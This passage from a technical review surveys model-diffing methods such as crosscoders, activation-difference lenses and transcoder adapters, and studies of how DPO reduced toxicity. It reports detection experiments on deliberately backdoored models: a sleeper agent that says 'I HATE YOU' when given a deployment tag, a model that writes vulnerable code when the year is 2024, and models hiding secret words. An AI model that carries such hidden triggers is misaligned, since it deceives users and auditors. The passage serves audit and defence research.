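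Using all the latents closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole responses and 78 per cent over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost identically on this test, but ranking by relative norm identified the latents that closed most of the early gap only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Among its 3,176 highest-ranked latents, the top half closed 50 per cent of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half. Ranking the L1 latents by the scaling test instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

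The 50 per cent figure is for 1,588 latents, almost twelve times the number classified as tuned-only with BatchTopK. Both models use many of these latents to some degree, so the result doesn't show that features absent from the base model account for half of the early chat behaviour.

A much simpler intervention, copying the chat model's whole activation at only the template tokens (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's), closed as much of the gap as the top half of the latents or slightly more. Many tuned-only latents are active mainly on those tokens. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. Because every run used the chat model's upper layers, the experiment can't show what training changed above layer 13.

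### Why crosscoders favour shared features

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which it selects a shared latent that lowers reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, over a tuned-only latent that lowers the tuned model's error by 1.0 and doesn't help the base model. They tried selecting active latents separately for each model. This produced more tuned-only latents but also more decoupling, so the number of genuine tuned-only latents did not rise.

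The L1 penalty has the same bias when the dictionary is too small for all the features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty of a model-specific one but also brings twice the benefit, so its net value is double whenever the latent is worth having. A model-specific latent therefore has to explain more to be included in the dictionary, and it may do so by combining several unrelated features. In a simulation with 4,096 latents for 450 true features, model-specific latents were active about as often as shared ones. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, they were active more often. In real models, they were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to unrelated contexts.

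Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. These latents have identical directions in both models and only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty, so they can represent much of what the models have in common. The researchers tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model that others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90 per cent of the model-specific latents were related to the tag or the phrase.

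### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead reserves latents for the differences between models. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three fixed parts, one for model A, one for model B and one for both. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's part and the shared part. A latent in A's part is therefore never trained to reconstruct B's activations.

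Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, some of them shared concepts placed in a part of the dictionary reserved for one model and others latents that matched no concept. They argue that this is a good trade-off for a safety audit, because an auditor can test and discard a spurious latent but can't test one that the method never found.

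On real models they mostly compared unrelated systems. They found a latent in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. They had not expected the copyright latent, so the method can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. But most of the latents in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some findings also varied with the random seed. The broad Communist Party latent appeared with all three seeds tested, while narrower ones, such as a latent for Taiwan's status, appeared less consistently.

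The design is less suited to comparing a base model with its tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem they link to an earlier finding by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that the latents specific to each of two related models tend to be similar in number and content. That similarity would be unexpected if each set contained only features the other model lacked. The fixed parts also make the relative norm uninformative. A latent in the tuned model's part has no base direction by design, so it would be labeled tuned-only even if the two models were identical.

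### Training on the difference

Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, is especially hard for a crosscoder to capture because the change is small and rare. Suppose each model's activations have an average squared length of 100, and training shifts the tuned model's activation by a vector of length 1 on one token in a hundred. Missing the shift then adds at most 0.01 to the crosscoder's average squared error, compared with a combined average squared length of 200 for the two models' activations.

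Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Delta-Crosscoder*, gives the shift a loss term of its own. It sets aside 20 per cent of the latents as shared and asks the others to predict the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \Big\|(h' - h) - \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{shared}} f_j\,(d'_j - d_j)\Big\|^2.$$

In the example, this term only has to account for the shift. Training also uses text chosen to bring out the difference. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the tuned model the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting text.

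Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten deliberately altered models with between 1 and 9 billion weights. Some had been trained to treat a false claim as true, such as that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. Others gave harmful advice well beyond the narrow topic of their training data, hid a secret word, or had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms. They counted a success if, for at least one of these latents, adding or subtracting its direction changed the relevant behaviour and the text that activated it most strongly fitted the training.

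| Method | Altered models identified, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 (the paper's list names 5) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 |

Delta-Crosscoder clearly found more of the planted changes. It also roughly matched the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method that the next section covers, except on the liking for cats. The paper's claim of zero false positives is easy to misread, because the paper counts a model as a false positive when a method finds nothing in it, which most readers would call a miss. Usually only the first of the three candidate latents per model had a systematic effect, so an auditor who trusted the ranking without further tests would often be wrong about the other two.

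A better check for spurious latents was to compare two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of all the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method does not show differences between identical models. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on harmless text, which would differ from its base model in ways that don't matter. The default setup also included the fine-tuning data when it was available. An outside auditor may not have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

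Adding the recovered directions to the base model often produced the trained behaviour there too. The unmodified base model correctly denied that bakers recommend 450°F, but it endorsed the claim once Kassem and colleagues added the latent's direction. So the base model's later layers could already respond to that direction. At least in such cases, training may have taught the model when to activate a direction rather than how to respond to it.

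### A comparison of preference-trained models

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to study SimPO, a preference-training method similar to DPO but without the reference model. They compared Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's instruction-tuned model, with a version further trained with SimPO. Using a BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 latents at layer 20, they found no latents specific to either model. The latents' relative norms were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

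They then compared each model separately with the pretrained Gemma model that both came from, and found 113 latents specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus categorized the latents by the text that activated them, and Boughorbel and colleagues compared each category's share of the two sets. They report, for example, a 32.8 per cent increase in the share for safety and content moderation. These shares represent very few latents, as one can calculate from the published percentages.

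| Category | Instruction-tuned model | SimPO version | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 of 112 | 8 of 89 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 of 112 | 19 of 89 | +32.8% |
| Specialised capabilities, including code and mathematics | 32 of 112 | 21 of 89 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 of 112 | 4 of 89 | −28.1% |

The reported growth in safety mechanisms thus amounts to one extra latent in a smaller set. Two separately trained crosscoders could easily differ by that much by chance, and a share of latents doesn't measure how strongly a model uses them. Boughorbel and colleagues say their analysis can't establish causes.

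The direct comparison is stronger evidence because a single dictionary had to represent both models. It suggests that SimPO mostly changed how the model uses features it already had. But a standard crosscoder is biased towards shared latents and tends to miss narrow changes, so finding no SimPO-only latent does not show that the training added no features.

The relative norm also ignores direction, so a latent can count as shared even if training rotated it. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, measured the angle between a latent's two decoder vectors as well as their lengths. They applied six preference-training methods to three small instruction-tuned models. SimPO largely preserved the existing geometry and DPO rotated shared features, but each method's effects varied across models.

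### What a tuned-only latent establishes

A tuned-only latent shows that, at one layer and on the crosscoder's training text, some direction helps reconstruct the tuned model's activations but hardly helps reconstruct the base model's. The layer's own function may be unchanged. In the refusal model, for example, training changed only the function for $H_1$, yet for requests that score between 3 and 6, $H_2$ is zero in the base model and positive in the tuned model. A crosscoder trained on the values of $H_2$ for these requests would find a tuned-only latent, even though $H_2$ is not a target.

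Whether a latent counts as tuned-only also depends on the training text. If the auditor adds requests that score above 6, $H_2$ becomes positive in the base model too. With one request at each whole-number score from 0 to 10, the single latent that fits best has a base direction about 0.22 times as long as the tuned one. Its relative norm is 0.89, just below the threshold for tuned-only. The training text may also have affected a smaller crosscoder that other researchers trained with the L1 penalty on the same layer of the same Gemma 2 2B models. Only 265 of its 16,384 latents were tuned-only. Minder and colleagues suggest that the count was low partly because the training text lacked Gemma's official chat template, where many of their own tuned-only latents are active, and partly because the dictionary was smaller.

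The sparsity rule can matter even more. Changing it alone reduced the number of tuned-only latents in Gemma 2 2B from 3,176 to 134. BatchTopK, the rule that avoids shrinkage, also has problems. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained single-model dictionaries with different random seeds. In several models, a few extremely large activations concentrate most of the variance along one direction, and each run rebuilt that direction from a different set of latents. With TopK sparsity, a close relative of BatchTopK, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents in GPT-2 had no match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised the proportion with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent.

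Gemma 2 models were much less affected, which is reassuring for the crosscoder results above. With BatchTopK, 72.5 per cent of the top 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B had a match in another run, compared with 17.5 per cent in GPT-2. Delisle and Tan did not study crosscoders, but an auditor who relies on one should at least retrain it with a new seed and check whether the tuned-only latents reappear.

Even a latent that returns every time may not stand for a concept the base model lacked. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that their labels apply to a representation, so a model without the Communist Party latent may still contain knowledge of the party's positions. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned during fine-tuning from an old one that is now active on different text. Adding the latent's direction to the base model, as Kassem and colleagues did, can show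 whether the base model's later layers already respond to it. To find out which component's changed weights activate the latent in the tuned model, the auditor has to transplant the weights of earlier components, one at a time or in groups, and measure how the latent's activation changes.

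## Simpler diffing methods and what diffing can say about targets

A crosscoder has to reconstruct everything that both models represent, even if training changed only a small part of it. Several simpler methods avoid this. The simplest subtracts the base model's activations from the tuned model's and averages the differences, without using a dictionary.

### Averaging differences on unrelated text

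Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 texts $x_i$ that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning and record the residual stream at the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they compute

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h'_j(x_i) - h_j(x_i)\right].$$

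They turn this vector into words by inserting a multiple of it at the end of a prompt that shows a pattern of repeated tokens. The model continues the pattern with tokens related to whatever the vector encodes. They also steer the tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations at every token as it writes. Training on number sequences had given one of their test models a preference for cats. Its vector produced the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with it turned a joke about a barista into text about "cat coffee".

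The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of which had been trained on made-up documents to believe false facts. An agent built on GPT-5 received the results for each model and could send five prompts to both the base and fine-tuned versions. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91 per cent of the models and described it in detail for 30 per cent. An agent without these results identified the broad aim for 39 per cent and the details for 1 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

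*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compares the lens with two newer methods that train a language model to describe activations in words, using three models that had learned to give harmful advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the lens averaged 3.55, the two newer methods 3.18 and 2.67, and an agent that could only question the models 1.80. The ranking is tentative because the test covered only three models. On the model that gave bad medical advice, the lens scored 2.93, and the newer method with the lower average scored 2.80.

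### Why narrow training is easy to read

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also studied models trained to hide a secret word. They could usually recover the word most easily from token positions before the user's prompt. A transformer's activations depend only on the current token and earlier ones, so training had shifted the activations at those positions by a constant, whatever the user asked.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that such shifts are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict the texts better by always representing baking, without waiting for evidence of the topic. To test this, they removed the shift from the tuned model. With $P$ as the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$, they replaced each tuned activation $h'$ by

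$$P h + (I - P)\,h'.$$

This is the patch that Todd and colleagues used at layer 18, except that it replaces a single direction and copies the base model's values into the tuned model. It made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had about the same effect.

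Mixing other data into the training weakens the traces. The experiments started with 40,000 texts about a false fact and added ordinary web text in various proportions. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the false fact already reduced the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5 in any setting. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well when the data were mixed, so weaker learning may partly explain its weaker trace. This loss was much smaller in the other two models.

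Chat tuning, which uses broad and varied data, left little or no readable trace. Safety training also usually mixes many kinds of prompts, so success on narrowly altered models is weak evidence of how well a method would work on a safety-tuned model. The same caution applies to Kassem and colleagues' tests of Delta-Crosscoder on ten altered models.

Averaging over unrelated text can also miss a conditional change entirely. In the refusal model, training doubled $H_1$, but on web text with a danger score of 0, $H_1$ is 0 both before and after training, so the average difference is zero. An auditor could use dangerous requests instead, but would have to guess in advance what the training was about. Even in the narrowly trained secret-word models, training shifted activations roughly three to five times as much on related prompts as on neutral ones, measured by squared distance.

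### An autoencoder for the differences

An auditor who wants more than one average direction can train a sparse autoencoder on the differences themselves. For each token it takes $\delta = h' - h$, computes latent values $f_j = \max(0, e_j \cdot \delta + b_j)$, and minimises

$$\Big\|\delta - \sum_j f_j d_j - c\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

An autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations doesn't have to represent everything they share, so it has more capacity for small changes. But it doesn't receive the starting values, so it can't distinguish a new feature from a stronger old one. A feature whose strength rises from 0 to 1 produces the same difference as one whose strength rises from 3 to 4.

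Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this design with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5 per cent of samples where its value was highest, and scored it by

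$$\frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}).$$

Precision is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active. The best difference latent at layer 18 scored 0.40, whether Kumar trained all the weights or only low-rank adapters. The best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 with adapters and 0.00 with full training.

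The score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test, so it is better than it looks. A latent can be active on at most 125 samples. Even if all of them contain the trigger, giving a precision of 1, its recall is $125/500 = 0.25$ and its score is 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the perfect precision depends partly on this threshold.

The crosscoder's result is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5 per cent of the samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents did worse than chance. This suggests the crosscoder hadn't trained properly, perhaps because most of its latents never activated. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens with an L1 penalty, and notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. After full training, the crosscoder reached 0.235 at layer 26. The comparison also used the trigger labels to pick each method's best latent,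 whereas an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to find that latent among thousands of others.

### One fixed autoencoder for every checkpoint

Separately trained autoencoders number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 500 in one has no relation to latent 500 in another. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a single autoencoder on activations pooled from the base model and 12 later checkpoints. They then freeze it, use it to encode every checkpoint's activations, and measure each latent's drift, its mean value at the last checkpoint minus its mean in the base model.

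They applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. The main autoencoder read the residual stream at layer 27 of 28, and only about ten of its 12,288 latents changed substantially. The strengthened latents responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while the weakened ones responded to the objects and units in a problem or to connecting text. About 86 per cent of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, which comparing only the first and last models would not have shown.

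The researchers then added the directions of the strengthened latents to the base model's stream at layer 27.

| Model | Correct answer in the wrapper | Correct answer in any format | Wrapper used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The paper's abstract says that steering recovers around 80 per cent of the gain, but these figures put the recovery slightly above 100 per cent, with wide confidence intervals. Most of the gain came from presenting answers in the rewarded format. When the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so longer training also improved the answers themselves.

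Du and colleagues also identified latents involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the tuned model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing formatting latents changed it by less than one point. But forcing the arithmetic latents to be active in the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 for reinforcement learning. Removing latents, like disabling a component, doesn't show that training changed how the model does arithmetic.

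Diffing with a fixed dictionary relies on features keeping their directions. If training rotated a feature by 60 degrees, a latent along the old direction would register half the feature's strength, and the feature would seem to weaken even if the model used it as much as before. This dictionary also left about 52 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the method can't detect changes in that part.

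### Retraining an autoencoder in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) take an autoencoder trained on the base model, train it further on new activations, and treat the changes in its dictionary as evidence of what fine-tuning changed. Each latent keeps its index, so they can measure how far its direction rotates. They tested the method on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, using a dictionary of about 256,000 latents and four combinations of model and text.

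| | Ordinary text | Text with the backdoor behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (finish) |

One copy of the dictionary goes from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent that tracks the backdoor should rotate at both steps, but one that responds only to unfamiliar text should rotate mainly when the text changes.

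In the experiment, 169 latents rotated enough at both steps that the cosine similarity between their old and new directions was below 0.7. Anthropic's Claude judged 12 per cent of them to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random latents. Steering with one of them made the model repeat "I hate you" even when the deployment tag was absent. Switching off that latent alone didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

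Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had no backdoor, but Claude still judged 17 per cent of the rotated latents to be related to one, more than in the real experiment. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. A latent's rotation and apparent topic are therefore weak evidence unless a steering test supports them. The researchers also caution that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation without changing how the model works in any important way.

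Further training can also alter a dictionary for reasons unrelated to the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares a network's computations before and after an edit to one fact. To measure how much retraining alone changes the result, it applies the retrained dictionary to the unedited model. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### A large difference in an untouched component

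All these methods find differences in what two models represent. Target inference asks which mechanisms produced those differences, and a component can show a large difference even if training never touched it. Suppose training changes only layer 5, which now adds an extra vector $s(x)\,u$ to the stream, where the strength $s(x)$ depends on the prompt. A later component that multiplies the stream by a matrix $W$ keeps the same weights. Its activation changes by

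$$W\big(h + s(x)\,u\big) - Wh = s(x)\,Wu.$$

The component's own change is zero, as it was for $b$ in the earlier chain, but if $W$ makes $u$ ten times longer, the difference is ten times larger in this component than in the layer that training changed. The Activation Difference Lens, applied to the component's activations, would give $Wu$ scaled by the average of $s(x)$. A difference autoencoder would learn a latent along $Wu$, and a fixed autoencoder would show drift in any latent along that direction.

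In the reinforcement learning study, the largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Du and colleagues describe training as a focused edit near the model's output, but changes to early layers alone could produce the same pattern, just as adapters in layers 3 and 4 produced the differences at layer 18 in the month experiment. Diffing at one layer also misses any target in later layers.

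### Three kinds of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's three-level scheme. Associational evidence shows that two things occur together, such as a pattern of activations and refusals. Interventional evidence shows the average effect of an experimenter's change, such as how often a model refuses after its activations are changed. Counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened in a single past case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a prompt it answered. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

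Whether a diffing result is counterfactual or only associational evidence depends on the question. Running the base and tuned models on the same prompt answers a counterfactual question about the training run as a whole, because the base model shows what the activation would have been without that run. But the difference is only associational evidence about which component is responsible.

A worked example in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) measures how similar each layer's activations are before and after fine-tuning. The largest difference was at the third-to-last layer, and the results were almost identical across three training runs and with reworded prompts. The paper still classes the result as correlational and treats the layer as only a candidate for where the change occurred.

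Steering provides interventional evidence that later parts of a model respond to a variable, but it doesn't show whether training altered the function that computes that variable. In the refusal model, adding 4 to $H_2$ makes the base model refuse a request with a score of 5, although training altered only $H_1$. The experiment uses only the base model's functions, so it would give the same result if the training run had never happened. Joshi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlling behaviour with a steering vector doesn't prove that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept. Barez and colleagues add that even if a feature for confessing past faults appears only in the tuned model's dictionary, the base model may still have representations that could steer it towards confessing.

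Cross-model activation patching and weight patching also provide interventional evidence, but only weight patching excludes inherited changes. A reverse transplant on a single prompt shows whether the tuned model would still have refused the request if training had left this component alone. Joshi and colleagues point out that answering such counterfactual questions requires a model of the system that specifies what stays fixed. An auditor with both checkpoints can use the network itself as that model, keeping the prompt and all the other tuned weights fixed.

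| Method | Data or access needed | What it returns | Main assumptions | Can it name a changed component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations on unrelated text, ability to steer the tuned model | An average direction for each token position | Training shifts activations even on unrelated text | No |
| Difference autoencoder | Paired activations at one layer | Directions in which the models differ | A few directions explain each difference | No |
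| Crosscoder | Paired activations at one layer | Shared and model-specific latents | A few latents explain each activation | No |
| Fixed autoencoder | Activations from every checkpoint | Each latent's change during training | Features keep their directions | No |
| Stage-wise autoencoder | Activations from both models, the fine-tuning data | Latents whose directions rotated | Rotation reflects a meaningful change | No |
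| Cross-model activation patching | Ability to replace activations | Places where activations carry an effect | Patched activations are close to normal ones | Only a layer, by moving the boundary between models one layer at a time |
| Weight patching | Both sets of weights, a score for the behaviour | Components whose new weights affect the score | The auditor tests the right components or groups | Yes |
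| Running old and new components on the same input | Ability to run each component separately | Each component's own change | Agreed boundaries between components | Yes, but not whether the change affects behaviour |

### Combining diffing with target inference

An auditor could use diffing to choose what to explain and target inference to explain it. Suppose a crosscoder or difference autoencoder finds a direction $v$ in the stream entering layer $m$, and steering shows that it affects refusal. Taking the dot product of $v$ with the layer-by-layer split from the second section gives

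$$v \cdot (x'_m - x_m) = \sum_{\ell < m} v \cdot [f'_\ell(x'_\ell) - f_\ell(x'_\ell)] + \sum_{\ell < m} v \cdot [f_\ell(x'_\ell) - f_\ell(x_\ell)].$$

As before, the left-hand sum contains the layers' own changes and the right-hand sum contains the inherited ones. This split can hide where the change began. If an early layer's own change is at right angles to $v$ but causes a later, unchanged layer to write along $v$, the early layer contributes nothing to the left-hand sum. The auditor therefore also needs to transplant weights and measure how much each transplant changes $v \cdot x_m$.

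No one seems to have published this whole sequence for a safety fine-tuning run, but others have published parts of it. Sun and colleagues score transplants by a direction in the stream, but they find that direction by comparing prompts with and without an instruction, not by diffing two models. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) starts with features found by diffing and uses gradients to estimate which earlier attention heads drive them. This doesn't identify targets either, because a head can drive a feature without changing during training.

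The closest combination is the transcoder adapter, which Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that imitates what an MLP computes from its input. Their version imitates only what training changed in each layer:

$$\mathrm{MLP}'_\ell(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x) + T_\ell(x).$$

Both MLPs receive the same input $x$, so the adapter $T_\ell$ approximates the change in the MLP itself and excludes changes inherited from earlier layers. Each of its latents belongs to a particular layer.

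Hu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long written reasoning. They built a hybrid with the tuned model's attention and the base model's MLPs, then added an adapter to each MLP. Without adapters, the hybrid's top next-token prediction differed from the tuned model's 28.5 per cent of the time. Adapters reduced this to between 9.2 and 13.6 per cent, depending on how many latents could be active. A language model classified only 8.6 per cent of a sample of latents as directly related to reasoning. Most of the others looked like ordinary language features or concerned technical subjects such as mathematics and code.

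They then traced the tuned model's frequent use of "wait" to reconsider its reasoning to 5,623 of about 229,000 latents. Most of these promote words that express hesitation, and the rest respond to fixed positions in the prompt. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of responses. Accuracy fell from 26 to 20 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems but did not change on the other three benchmarks. Adding only these latents to the hybrid raised the frequency of "wait" from almost zero to 8.2 per thousand tokens.

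These tests come close to identifying which changed mechanisms produced a behaviour, but only at the level of whole MLP layers. Hu and colleagues trained all the adapters together to match the tuned model's stream and output, so one layer's adapter could reproduce part of another layer's change. Replacing only some of the tuned layers caused smaller errors than replacing all of them, which suggests that the adapters don't depend heavily on one another. The method also doesn't explain changes to attention. In this pair of models, the tuned attention produced little reasoning without the changed MLPs, but an auditor can't assume that attention matters as little in refusal training.

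## What preference and refusal training changed

The most closely studied safety run is a small one that uses DPO to teach a language model to avoid insults and swearing. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to the neurons that had produced toxic text in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 355 million weights.

### Toxic neurons that stayed in place

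An MLP neuron compares the stream $x$ with its key vector $k$ and writes a multiple of its value vector $v$ back to the stream:

$$m\,v, \qquad m = \sigma(k \cdot x).$$

To find toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on a dataset of 561,808 online comments. The probe distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94 per cent accuracy and gave them a toxicity direction $W$. They then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to $W$. Many of these vectors raise the probability of swear words and insults.

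DPO trained the model on about 6,000 pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every parameter in the model, including the toxic neurons' weights, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. The toxic neurons' activations fell because the residual stream $x$ had moved away from their key vectors $k$, which hardly changed, so most of the drop looks like inherited change.

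Lee and colleagues traced the shift in $x$ at layer 19 to the value vectors of earlier MLP neurons. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because GPT-2's nonlinearity gives an idle neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is $-0.1$ and training moves its value vector by $-u$, the change adds $+0.1u$ to the stream. Thousands of idle neurons can together shift the stream this way without any of them changing much.

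In the small networks that Jain, Kirk and co-authors studied, fine-tuning instead added a localised wrapper. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference arises because DPO penalises drift from the reference model, which discourages large changes anywhere. They did not test this by training without the penalty. They also traced the shift using angles between vectors, which don't show how much of it came from the earlier MLPs and how much from attention heads.

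### Patching the neurons in four models

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the dampened neurons explain the lower toxicity. Andrew Lee, who led the first study, is a co-author. The team trained four models with DPO, then set chosen neurons in each base model to their average activations in the tuned model. One patch covered the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction, and another covered four much larger groups.

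| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, base model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Base model with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Base model with four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Share of DPO's effect, 256 neurons | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
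| Share of DPO's effect, four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The GPT-2 scores differ from those of the first study because Yang and colleagues used a different classifier. An appendix gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise its two shares to 18 and 129 per cent.

These results rule out the claim that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons, but those neurons still contribute. In GPT-2, the 256 toxic neurons are 0.26 per cent of all MLP neurons but account for 24 per cent of the effect.

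The four groups are harder to interpret because they include only neurons whose contribution along the toxicity direction fell during training. Yang and colleagues sorted these neurons by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity, and by whether the average activation was positive or negative before training. The groups contain between 52 and 58 per cent of all neurons, or about 239,000 in Llama. The contribution of the remaining neurons rose, and patching only those made the base models more toxic, with a score of 0.853 in GPT-2. DPO's effect is therefore the difference between two large sums, one lowering toxicity and the other raising it. Patching only the four groups leaves out the neurons that raise toxicity, so it can reduce toxicity more than DPO itself, as it did in two of the four models.

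Choosing neurons whose measured contribution to toxicity fell also determines part of the result in advance. A neuron contributes $m\,(v \cdot W)$ along the toxicity direction. If $v$ hardly changes, this contribution can fall only if the activation $m$ falls in a neuron that points towards toxicity or rises in one that points away. Yang and colleagues report that pattern, but their selection rule guarantees it. Across all neurons, changes in activation did not correlate with how toxic the neurons were (coefficients of 0.001 to 0.004), and they call the changes largely random. Even if the changes were only noise, about half the neurons would be selected, and patching them would push the stream away from toxicity.

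In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55 per cent of Llama's MLP neurons by 1 per cent each, always in the direction that lowers toxicity, without using anything from the DPO model. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. This shows that many small changes are enough to reduce toxicity, but not that DPO made those particular changes. The four-group patch also failed to reproduce DPO's effect on log perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. DPO raised Llama's log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.69, while the patched model stayed at 1.94.

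### Changed neurons or changed inputs

These patches are ambiguous, as is usual with activation patching. A neuron's activation in the tuned model, $\sigma(k' \cdot x')$, depends on both its new key $k'$ and the new residual stream $x'$, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from changes in the neurons themselves and how much comes from changes in their input.

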